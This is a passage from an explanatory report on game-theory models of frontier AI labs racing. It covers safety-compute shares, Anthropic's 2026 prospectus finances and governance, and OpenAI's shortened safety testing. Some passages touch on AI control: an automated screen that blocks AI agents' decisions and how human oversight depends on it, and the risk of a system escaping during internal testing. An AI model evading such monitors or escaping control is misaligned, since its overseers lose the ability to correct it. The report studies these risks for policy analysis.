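Each firm can race by developing at full speed, or pace itself by staying level with the threshold. Suppose that at full speed a firm's own progress raises its profits by 20 percent a year and its rival's progress lowers them by 10 percent, and that the threshold rises at half of full speed. If both firms slow to the safe pace, each firm's net profit growth falls from 10 percent a year to 5 percent. A leader that slows while its rival keeps racing gives up half of the 20 points of growth from its own progress, or 10 points a year. If the risk of disaster is constant above the threshold, there are three possible outcomes.

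| Risk above the threshold | Equilibrium | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% a year | Racing only | Faster growth is worth the risk, even compared with pacing together |
| 5% to 10% a year | Either racing or pacing | Slowing is worthwhile if the rival also slows, but not if it always races |
| Over 10% a year | Pacing, not racing | A leader gains by slowing even against a rival that always races |

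The cutoffs are (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, where *g* is the threshold's speed as a fraction of full speed, *α* is the gain from a firm's own progress, and *β* is the loss from its rival's progress. If the risk rises with distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace the varying risk with a single equivalent rate, and the same cutoffs apply.

In the middle range, both firms would prefer pacing but can still end up racing because each expects the other to race. The pacing strategy also doesn't guarantee a safe start. If capabilities are already far above the threshold, the firms would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up, so they keep racing.

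The model doesn't include budgets, but it suggests two ways that money could help. Money could speed up safety progress, which makes pacing easier to sustain. If the threshold rose at 60 percent of full speed instead of 50, the cutoffs in the example would fall to 4 and 8 percent, so a risk of 9 percent would rule out permanent racing. Patience also helps when the risk grows with distance above the threshold, and a firm with ample reserves can probably be more patient than one that needs revenue this year. But since neither firm controls the threshold in the model, it doesn't show that firms would pay to raise it.

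Secrecy makes pacing harder. Developers use new AI systems internally before releasing them, so a firm could race in secret and build a lead before its rival noticed. The threat that discovery would start a race can deter cheating, but in the middle range it does so only if the delay before release is short enough. In the example, with firms discounting the future at 30 percent a year, the longest delay at which the threat still deters cheating is about ten months when the risk is 6 percent a year, and about six years when it is 9 percent. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that developers should be open about their internal capabilities. In this version of the model, an AI system poses a danger only once it is released, which understates the risk if a system could escape during internal testing.

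Armstrong and his colleagues found that knowing more about rivals increases the danger. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), who model countries racing to develop a dangerous military technology, explain why information can either increase or reduce it. Countries that discover they are far apart in capability compete less, while those that discover they are close cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also find that public information about capabilities is less risky than private information. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the main benefit of openness is that competitors can punish a rival for breaking a promise. Armstrong's teams can't do this because they choose their level of safety only once.

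### One restrained lab and a common rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares labs that race with labs that follow a common rule. In the model, three labs pass through a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab puts 5 percent of its computing power into safety research, chooses how much to put into capability research, and gives the rest to customers. Safety knowledge builds up every month and makes later models less dangerous. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. If no catastrophe occurs, a lab that is a year ahead of a rival has 2.5 times the rival's odds of winning a commercial prize.

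Slowing down gives safety researchers more time. A lab accepts another month's delay only if it reduces the cumulative hazard by enough. Gan calls this minimum the hurdle, and for each of *N* racing labs it is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* is how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's final value. With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25 percent, *κ* = 7.5 percent and *π* = 0.5, the hurdle is about 8.3 percent. Waiting accounts for 0.25 points. Another 0.5 arises because each lab ignores the hazard it imposes on the other two, and the remaining 7.5 comes from the risk of losing the prize. Under a common rule, all labs slow together and none loses ground, so the hurdle is only the 0.25 percent cost of waiting.

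| Case | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, prize unrelated to speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

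These figures follow from scenario inputs and are not estimates of real risks. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing labs put half of their compute into research. Gan then set *κ*, the strength of the contest for the prize, to the value that makes labs choose that share. The model therefore shows only how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a race, not that real labs race because of the prize. If the catastrophe risk at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, no value of *κ* makes labs choose the assumed share.

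Requiring more safety spending without limiting speed reduces risk much less than the common rule does. If every lab has to put 25 percent of its compute into safety, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53.6 percent, compared with 4.1 percent if the labs coordinate their research. Racing labs respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their compute, which leaves nothing for customers. A real company couldn't do that for long, but the labs in this model ignore revenue during the takeoff period.

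Better safety methods produce a similar response. If safety research becomes 25 percent more productive, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent if labs kept their original speed. Racing labs instead speed up, which uses up part of the gain and leaves the risk at 66 percent. Rasmussen expected people to respond to wider safety margins in the same way.

More compute raises the chance of catastrophe in this model, largely because Gan makes safety learning depend on the share of compute that goes to safety, while the speed of capability research depends on the amount it receives. If every lab had twice as much compute throughout and kept the same shares, capability research would run about 1.4 times as fast. The takeoff period would shrink from 18 months to about 14, and the chance of catastrophe would rise to slightly more than 81 percent. If safety research also benefited from the amount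 of compute, the increase in risk would be smaller and might disappear.

One lab slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule does. Each of the three labs contributes a third of the hazard, so if one adopted the common rule's pace and the other two kept their own, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to about 61 percent. Gan finds that the other two would slow part of the way to the rule's pace, so the risk would be somewhat lower, but still far above the 6 percent reached when the rule binds all three.

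If one lab slows down slightly, its rivals may speed up. With three labs, the rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab keeps regardless of who wins, and speed up if it is worth less. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues are more optimistic. In their account, a firm that credibly commits to caution should lead its rivals to slow down too. In Gan's model, however, each lab would break a voluntary pledge, because at the common rule's pace another month's delay reduces the cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points, far less than the 8.3 points a racing lab requires. For the same reason, Gan expects that the White House accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed, will not slow the race.

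### Who should give up compute?

A lab that gives more compute to safety has to take it from customers or from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares these options for a single lab whose regulator limits both how long each new capability is delayed and how much service customers lose. The lab starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety and 45 percent serving customers.

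Taking compute from customers does not change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each advance, but it also prolongs the danger at each capability level. Customers then wait longer both for better models and for the compute that capability research will free up at the end of the takeoff period.

The better source depends on how much of that compute customers can eventually use. If they can use all of it, their share will jump from 45 to 95 percent when the takeoff period ends. Delay would then lose more value, so customers should give up compute now. If the released chips don't suit customers' needs, their share stays at 45 percent, and it becomes better to slow capability research. The answer switches at a customer share of 63.5 percent after takeoff. It can also change if capability research starts with more than about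 64 percent of compute. Gan notes that in one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, which would make capability research the better source.

In the main scenario, customers give up services worth about two months of their average use. The lab uses most of the compute this frees for safety early, when it can protect against more of the danger to come. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or to 14 percent if it starts at 25. Cutting capability research as well would improve the result by less than one percentage point. These figures depend on the same scenario as the racing paper.

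Customers can't leave in this model. If a lab might lose customers to a rival with spare compute, it would have less room to shift compute from serving them to safety. A lab that feared losing the race wouldn't want to take that compute from capability research either.

### If losing isn't the end

Most of these models give one large prize to the winner. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) shows that such a prize can lead players to deploy AGI even when they expect a loss. Suppose being first to deploy is worth 100 if no disaster follows, but there is a 30 percent chance of a disaster in which each of two players loses 1,000. A player that deploys first expects 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 1,000 = −230. If its rival deploys first, with the same risk, it expects −300. Deploying first is therefore better by 70, and would still be better by 70 if each player stood to lose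 10,000, because both bear the loss whoever deploys. Tan calls the conditions under which this happens the "suicide region".

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, greater danger encourages restraint. The leader determines how far capabilities rise above the safety threshold, so if it slows down, both firms stay safe at least until the rival catches up. Tan also discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which restraint becomes stable once the harm from losing control of AGI outweighs the advantage of being first. That model concerns players who haven't yet started racing, while Tan's players assume their rival will go ahead. A developer's view of restraint therefore depends heavily on whether it thinks slowing down would make a disaster less likely or just let someone else cause it.

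Tan finds that sharing the prize can remove the reason to deploy at an expected loss. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* studies a promise by developers to share extraordinary profits. Suppose the winner of the earlier two-team race with *e* = 1 gives 40 percent of the prize to the loser. The follower now compares 0.6 × (*s* − 0.2) from winning with 0.4 × *s* from losing, and accepts defeat as long as *s* is at most 0.6. The leader can therefore raise *s* to 0.6, which lowers the chance of disaster from 80 to 40 percent.

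Liability can also work if it falls only on the developer that caused the disaster, because that cost doesn't cancel out. In Tan's model, the liability has to reach twice the cost of the disaster to one player. But a company can't pay more than it owns, and after a large enough disaster there may be nobody left to collect damages. Tan replies that the threat of liability can still deter careless deployment, since the same failure could cause either a smaller accident or an existential one.

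Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that reaching AGI first would let a country dominate all others. They describe the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If racing alone were worth only 2.5, because the loser could catch up or the winner would face more danger, each side would prefer to hold back as long as the other did. Each would still do better to race if the other raced, so the outcome would depend on what each expected the other to do, as in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model.

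A small lead may also not decide who wins. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a forum post, drops the assumption that whoever puts more into capabilities always wins. If a developer raises its chance of winning from 50 to 52 percent by lowering the chance that its AI is safe from 80 to 76 percent, its chance of winning safely falls from 40 to 39.5 percent. Even a developer that cares only about its own victory should therefore refuse to do this. In Gan's model, halving the contest's sensitivity to speed lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent.

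In Gan's model, labs stop racing if they all publish their capability findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, and each bears the full hazard its research adds, so all slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and omit some findings, and labs in other countries can use what they release. The model also covers only the risk of losing control of AI, so it leaves out the harm people might do with openly published systems.

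### If safety sells

In most of these models, safety spending earns nothing by itself, which is unrealistic for ordinary failures. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) observes that safety is hard to separate from product quality, so strong competition should encourage considerable investment in preventing many kinds of accident. For example, a business that fears an AI agent will delete its files has reason to prefer a more reliable agent. If safety helped a team win in Armstrong's model, so that the team with the higher *c* + *s* finished first, both teams would choose as much safety as possible, and more competition would do no harm.

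The same work argues that developers neglect research into rare catastrophes. Customers can't easily judge that risk, so extra money could improve everyday reliability while research on catastrophic risks stayed underfunded. A regulator who looked only at a developer's total safety spending would miss that shortfall.

Some safety research also speeds up capability research. This weakens the assumption that safety slows a developer down, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the danger. In Gan's second paper, these spillovers make it harder to set a safety share in advance, because the regulator doesn't know how the safety work will affect the pace of development.

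A related objection, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe among the arguments for racing, is that safety researchers need advanced models to study, so slowing capability research would also slow safety research. Gan's main scenario assumes that researchers learn as much from a month of safety research at a given share at the start of the takeoff period as at the end. This assumption favors long delays. In the extreme case where safety knowledge doesn't grow at all, extra months only prolong the danger, and neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down. The benefit of stretching 18 months to 69 therefore depends on researchers learning something useful from weaker models.

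### If nobody knows the danger

The developers in Gan's model and the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's know how the hazard depends on their choices, but real developers disagree about it. In the earlier example with cutoffs of 5 and 10 percent a year, two firms that believed the risk was 4 percent would race forever even if it was actually 12 percent. Extra money might help them measure the risk, but it wouldn't slow them down unless the findings changed their minds.

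In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), players compete by pushing an unsafe activity further, and passing an unknown threshold puts the survival of all of them at risk. In equilibrium, they all choose the same level of activity, even if some value the prize more than others, and only the most reckless player determines which levels are possible. A careful developer's attitude to risk therefore does not affect the outcome while a more reckless one remains in the race.

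Polborn also finds that the danger comes mainly from having at least two competitors, and that additional ones make the players less reckless. Mergers that reduced five developers to two would lower the risk in Gan's calculations but raise it in Polborn's model. In the 2026 model by Polborn, Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and having more firms increases the danger. A competition authority would need to know which model better describes AI development before it could use mergers to improve safety.

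A smaller disaster might reveal how dangerous the technology is. Tan predicts that such a warning would not stop the race, because the winner would still take everything. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, permanent racing would no longer be an equilibrium if a warning convinced both firms that the risk was 12 percent a year instead of 4. But if the warning raised their estimate only to 7 percent, they could still end up racing unless each expected the other to slow down.

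## How much slack AI developers have and how much goes to safety

Most race models give each developer a single stock of resources. A real developer needs money, compute, skilled staff and time, and it may have plenty of one and too little of another. The best public evidence on how much a developer has of each is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its initial public offering. Anthropic published it on October 26 and added third-quarter results on November 2, and its shares began trading on November 19.

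### Anthropic's money

By the end of June, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. On his blog, thezvi, Mowshowitz calls this the most striking new fact about the company. These holdings are unabsorbed slack, and they equaled 93 percent of the total raised. Some of the money came from the latest funding round, in May.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that investors bought 980 million shares in the IPO at $83 each, and that about $79.4 billion of the proceeds should go to Anthropic. Chip and cloud suppliers, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares privately. Together with the $131.8 billion that Anthropic held at the end of September, the two sales would give it about $237 billion, less whatever it has spent since.

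Anthropic has also promised to spend far more than that. The October prospectus left the total blank, and Mowshowitz put the compute contracts at roughly $800 billion. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the November amendment listed $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) adds that this excludes $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments under deals without a fixed price.

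Whether the company looks rich or stretched depends on which of these figures one compares.

| Comparison | Before the share sale | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash ÷ commitments due within 12 months ($69.8 billion) | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| Cash ÷ all commitments ($895.4 billion) | 0.15 | 0.26 |

The first line describes a firm that could pay its compute bills for more than a year without any customers. The second describes one that has promised to pay several times what it owns and needs many years of growing revenue to do so. Both descriptions are accurate because the contracts run for up to two decades. In Cyert and March's terms, each contract raises required payments in the year it falls due, so today's cash is a poor guide to slack in 2029.

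By a rough calculation, Anthropic's required payments will rise from an average of $5.8 billion a month in the first year to $9.7 billion a month, or $116 billion a year, over the following 39 months. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports that about $447.5 billion of the commitments fall due before the end of 2030, and $378 billion of that remains after the first year. Anthropic earned $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter, slightly less than the first year's average payment. At the end of October, its sales were running at about $81 billion a year, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica*. That was $10 billion more than a month earlier. Sales may well outgrow the payments, but Anthropic couldn't make the payments if it stopped growing.

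Anthropic also has potential slack. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026) puts its liquidity at $146.6 billion including bank credit lines, which implies about $15 billion of unused credit. Anthropic can also pay up to $42 billion of its lease bills to the chipmaker Broadcom in debt notes instead of cash. The notes normally carry 9 percent interest. If Anthropic misses revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13 percent and Broadcom can convert the notes into shares at 85 percent of the market price. This reserve therefore becomes more expensive when the company would most need it.

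The usual ratios would be misleading here. Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, of which $94 billion came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments. These notes give their holders a claim on shares, so when the company became more valuable, it recorded a larger liability and a loss without paying out any cash. A debt-to-equity ratio that counted the notes as debt would show potential slack shrinking while investors were becoming more willing to supply money.

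A large cash reserve may also have to cover losses that insurance would cover for other firms. Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI accident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

### Compute

Anthropic had no spare compute in the third quarter. It usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026), but customers wanted more than it had booked. The company bought $5.0 billion of capacity at short notice, at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. This was one of the two main reasons it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third.

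Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $8.95 billion in the first half of the year and $18.8 billion in the first nine months, so the third quarter cost more than the first two combined. Much of this compute went to research, and research compute is the closest thing the company has to absorbed slack. Managers can move chips between research projects, including from a training run to a safety experiment, without signing a new contract, but every hour of chip time they move delays other work.

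Money can relieve the shortage, as the $5.0 billion purchase shows. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* points out that other companies run most of the world's AI chips, so a developer with cash can bid for some of them. The price will be high, and the purchase will appear as a loss in the developer's next quarterly report.

Getting rid of compute is harder than getting it. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report that most of Anthropic's cloud contracts can't be canceled, and that it must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic's contracts with SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok models, will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running. Some of the hardware Anthropic is leasing would also be hard to lease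 to someone else. UA.News cites an analyst at the ratings agency KBRA who thinks Google's specialized chips are riskier to re-lease than Nvidia's because fewer customers can use them.

### Staff

Anthropic employed about 5,300 people at the end of September. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that headcount had grown by about 170 percent in a year while revenue had grown by about 1,200 percent. Revenue per employee therefore rose nearly fivefold, from $1.4 million to more than $6.6 million. Each employee is now responsible for that much more business, and perhaps for more that can go wrong.

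The growth in headcount implies that at least 63 percent of the staff had worked there for less than a year. New researchers need training from experienced ones, who have the least time to give it. Hiring quickly can also make background checks worse, a risk Bunn saw in enlarged guard forces. CBS News notes that Anthropic warned investors of impostors applying for jobs to steal its secrets.

AI agents now do some of the work that would otherwise need people. According to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, or almost six per employee. An automated screen checked more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. Spending ten minutes reviewing each blocked decision would occupy 22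 people full time, which a company of this size can afford. At the same rate, reviewing even 1 percent of the decisions that passed the screen would take more than 10,000 people. The automation gives researchers more hours for other work but makes human oversight depend on how well the screen selects which decisions to block.

### Time

Measured by how long its cash would last, Anthropic has plenty of time. If it had earned no revenue from October and paid only its compute commitments, its September cash would have lasted about a year and a half, or nearly two and a half years with the proceeds of the share sale. Pausing the training of new models would cost far less, because customers would keep paying for the existing ones until a rival offered something better.

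Even a well-funded developer may have too little time to test a model before the next one arrives. Anthropic told investors that new models could develop so quickly that it couldn't evaluate and safeguard them properly. Rijo also found that the amended filing had new language about the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for matching precautions to capabilities. Anthropic said it might "imminently" meet the policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". A six-week evaluation takes up about a quarter of the time between models released six months apart, and about half if they are released three months apart. Money can pay for more evaluators, but it can't shorten tests that require watching how a system behaves over weeks.

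Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* distinguishes pacing within a company, which means putting safety before speed when the two conflict, from pacing across the field, which means preventing a race to the bottom. A company can fund pacing within its own walls from its reserves, but not pacing across the field, because how much of its lead remains depends on its rivals.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

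OpenAI ruled out going public in 2026, citing safety, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). It has published no prospectus to compare with Anthropic's, so what is known about its finances comes from testimony, leaks and documents for private investors. La Región's *La creadora de ChatGPT prevé salir a Bolsa en 2027* (2026) reports that such documents put its annualized revenue near $50 billion, about $20 billion less than forecast. OpenAI raised about $110 billion in March.

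OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Annualized revenue projects a recent period over a whole year, so it overstates a growing company's actual revenue for that year. Compute alone therefore probably cost OpenAI more than it earned. In September 2025 The Information reported that OpenAI expected to use up $115 billion of cash through 2029, but compute spending has tripled since, so that forecast may be too low. OpenAI's slack is therefore mostly potential slack, which would shrink quickly if investors lost confidence.

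Google DeepMind can draw on its parent, Alphabet, whose net profit in 2025 was about $132 billion, as much as Anthropic had in the bank. A bad quarter for Google's AI products wouldn't threaten the laboratory's existence. But DeepMind's managers have to ask for money that Alphabet could spend on data centers, other businesses or payments to shareholders. Alphabet doesn't publish the laboratory's budget or the part that goes to safety, so its accounts wouldn't show whether DeepMind was as short of safety researchers as the chemical plant with one engineer.

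### The published safety shares

Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three measurements to help the public follow AI development, including how compute is allocated. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development in the week of July 13 to 20.

News reports disagree about what a second figure, 12 percent, measures. The Indian Express describes it as the safety share of research done by AI. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives that share as 6 to 12 percent, depending on the type of research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead says that AI-driven research accounted for 12 percent of all research compute. The first reading is more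 likely because two of the three reports support it, but on either reading, safety's share of research as a whole is 6 percent.

The 6 percent is a share of research compute, which leaves out the chips that serve customers. If half of all compute went to research, safety would get 3 percent of the total. The figure also covers only one week, so a single large training run that started or ended in July could have changed it noticeably.

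OpenAI made the best-known promise in July 2023, when it set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. It said it would dedicate 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to this work over four years. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that it had never received the promised 20 percent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for compute.

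Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the share of its compute going to safety would have shrunk. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute about tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. Twenty percent of the 2023 stock would have been 6.7 percent of the total a year later and 2.2 percent after two years. The wording also allowed OpenAI to spread that amount over four years, which would have made the share even smaller.

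In 2023, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They wanted safety funding comparable to funding for capabilities. The proposal is a judgment about priorities, and they did not calculate whether a third would be enough.

### Why the shares are hard to compare

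| Figure | What it counts | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 6% (2026) | Compute for safety work | Research compute in one week |
| OpenAI, 20% (2023) | Compute promised for superalignment over four years | Compute secured by July 2023 |
| OpenAI, about 20% (2026) | Extra compute for monitoring | The inference compute it monitors |
| Bengio and colleagues, one third (2023) | Spending on safety and ethical use | AI research budgets |

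The third figure comes from Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*. Heath stresses that the 20 percent doesn't apply to all of OpenAI's internal inference (the running of trained models). Monitoring is a precaution during operation, whereas the 2023 promise was for research. A developer could report a large total by adding these two different uses together.

Safety's share of compute also differs from its share of spending. Suppose a developer spends 80 percent of its research budget on compute and 20 percent on salaries. If safety work gets 6 percent of the compute and a fifth of the researchers, its share of the budget is 8.8 percent. Safety researchers who mostly analyze models by hand may do a lot of work with few chips.

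The largest difficulty is work that serves both safety and capability. Training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do something harmful and much easier to sell. Anthropic counted compute that advanced both equally as capability work, so it called its estimate conservative. Suppose 6 percent of research compute went to pure safety work and 20 percent to work that served both equally. The safety share would be 6 percent by Anthropic's rule, 16 percent if half of the shared work counted as safety, and 26 percent if all of it did. A company that wanted to look careful could report almost any of these figures without changing what its researchers did.

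Independent checks could reduce the room for this. Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators from several organizations and give them access to internal data so they can monitor measures such as these. The evaluators would need a common definition to compare two developers.

### Can Anthropic afford more?

If Anthropic had spent 6 percent of all its compute and infrastructure costs on safety, not just 6 percent of the research part, safety compute would have cost $1.1 billion over nine months. The actual cost was lower, assuming the July week was typical. That cost, which doesn't include researchers' pay, was at most 3 percent of operating expenses and less than 1 percent of September's cash.

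Raising the share to a third would have cost at most another $5.1 billion over nine months at the same prices. Anthropic paid about that much in one quarter for compute at short notice to meet customer demand, so it could have bought the same amount for safety research. Its loss for the nine months would then have been $6.4 billion instead of $1.3 billion, and it might not have had enough researchers to use the extra compute well.

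Anthropic also recorded a $2.0 billion non-cash expense in the third quarter for matching its employees' donations. Cyert and March would call this a slack payment if staff would have stayed without it. Money is evidently not the main limit on safety research at Anthropic, though it could become one if revenue stopped growing before the larger bills came due.

### Who may draw on the slack

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Its purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. This legally protects directors who spend cash on safety that brings no profit, which Jensen would have called a misuse of it, but it doesn't require them to spend any particular amount. Under Delaware law, only shareholders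 with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this duty, not the people a disaster would harm.

Two small groups hold most of the formal power at Anthropic. The seven co-founders control a single special share with 50.1 percent of the vote on ordinary matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Amazon and Google, whose stakes are each worth more than $100 billion, hold non-voting shares.

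The trust is a weaker check than its four seats suggest. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees support them, and he thinks its members look better suited to good corporate governance than to AI safety. Choosing directors is also a slow way to influence a budget, because a trustee who thought 6 percent was too little could replace directors who disagreed but could not directly assign chips to a safety team.

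Critics see the founders' power as the main problem. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) objects that public shareholders must simply trust seven people to do the right thing. The arrangement protects the founders if they want to spend heavily on precautions, but it would also protect them if they later decided to spend less.

Investors can still apply pressure without votes. Hindustan Times reports that 1.77 billion stock options are outstanding. If the share price fell by $10, their holders, probably in large part employees, could lose up to $17.7 billion. Staff who became rich in the listing have more slack in Mowshowitz's sense, because they can afford to resign over a dangerous decision. But most can't sell all their shares for months, and until then a costly delay would hurt them too. Analysts will also publish quarterly forecasts for Anthropic,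 and Caskey and Ozel's injury figures suggest that managers may put safety at risk to avoid missing one. Heath thinks the market would have reacted strongly if OpenAI had been a listed company when it kept its largest training run on hold.

After the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe. The founders' votes allow him to keep that promise, but nothing in the share structure requires him to.

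Other developers divide this power differently. A nonprofit foundation appoints the board of OpenAI's business, which is also a public benefit corporation. DeepMind negotiated with Google for years over greater independence but had not won it when the talks ended in 2021, so Alphabet's management controls its spare resources.

### Do only profit-maximizers stay at the frontier?

A sceptic can argue that none of these arrangements matter. The cost of frontier AI multiplies every few years, so a developer must keep attracting new investors or earning more from customers. Investors prefer the developer that promises the highest return. A company that gives up revenue for safety will promise less, so it will raise less money, buy less compute and fall behind. Any developer that remains at the frontier will therefore act like a profit-maximizer, regardless of its charter.

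The prospectus offers some support for this. Mowshowitz reads it as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own development, and he thinks the company played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that safety might not keep up.

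Alchian would reply that a developer only has to do better than its actual rivals. How easy that is depends on how far safety work sets it back. If a developer's compute grows by a factor *g* each year and it gives up a fraction *s* of that compute, it falls ln(1/(1 − *s*)) ÷ ln *g* years behind where it would have been. With threefold growth, giving up 6 percent means a delay of three weeks, and giving up a third means about four and a half months. The delay stays the same as long as the growth rate does. Three weeks is hardly enough to drive a firm from the frontier, but four and a half months might be, if the models with a large prize for the winner are right. The sceptic can add that a weaker product brings in less revenue to buy the next year's compute, which would widen the gap.

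The share sale also counts against the strongest form of the argument. Investors paid more than Anthropic's initial price range for shares in a company they couldn't control. Its directors may lawfully put safety before profit, and its prospectus had 93 pages of risks. But investors may have expected safety and profit not to conflict. If so, there is a limit to how much lost revenue they would accept for safety. Nobody yet knows that limit, and Anthropic would find out only by making a safety decision that cost a great deal of revenue.

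Some suppliers have reasons to keep a second or third developer at the frontier even if it isn't the most profitable. Google competes with Anthropic but also rents it compute and owns a large part of it, so Google gains something whichever of them wins. Nvidia and Broadcom sell to many developers and would lose business if only one survived. But these suppliers earn money when developers buy chips, so a long slowdown across the industry would hurt them all.

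## What AI developers did when safety and speed conflicted

Decisions about precautions that would slow a developer down are better evidence of how much it will give up for safety than its accounts are. The accounts can show only how much it could afford to give up. In 2025 and early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic chose speed in the best-known of these decisions. Later in 2026, both companies stopped work they had wanted to do.

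### Shorter tests and weaker promises

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had begun giving testers days instead of months to check new models for dangerous abilities. Eight people familiar with the testing said it had become less thorough because the company was hurrying to stay ahead. Some testers had less than a week with o3, a model OpenAI released that month. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Automation helps most when testers already know what to look for, but one person who had tested GPT-4, released in 2023, said testers had discovered some of its dangerous abilities only after two months.

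Rivals were hurrying too. That spring Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before it published a safety report on the model.

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the precautions it will take as models become more dangerous. In the new version, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's policy already had a similar exception.

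This exception makes more sense for some dangers than for others. If a rival's unprotected model already helps criminals break into computers, a second one may add little harm. But if the danger is that developers lose control of their models, each unprotected model adds its own risk. If each of two models has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is almost 4 percent.

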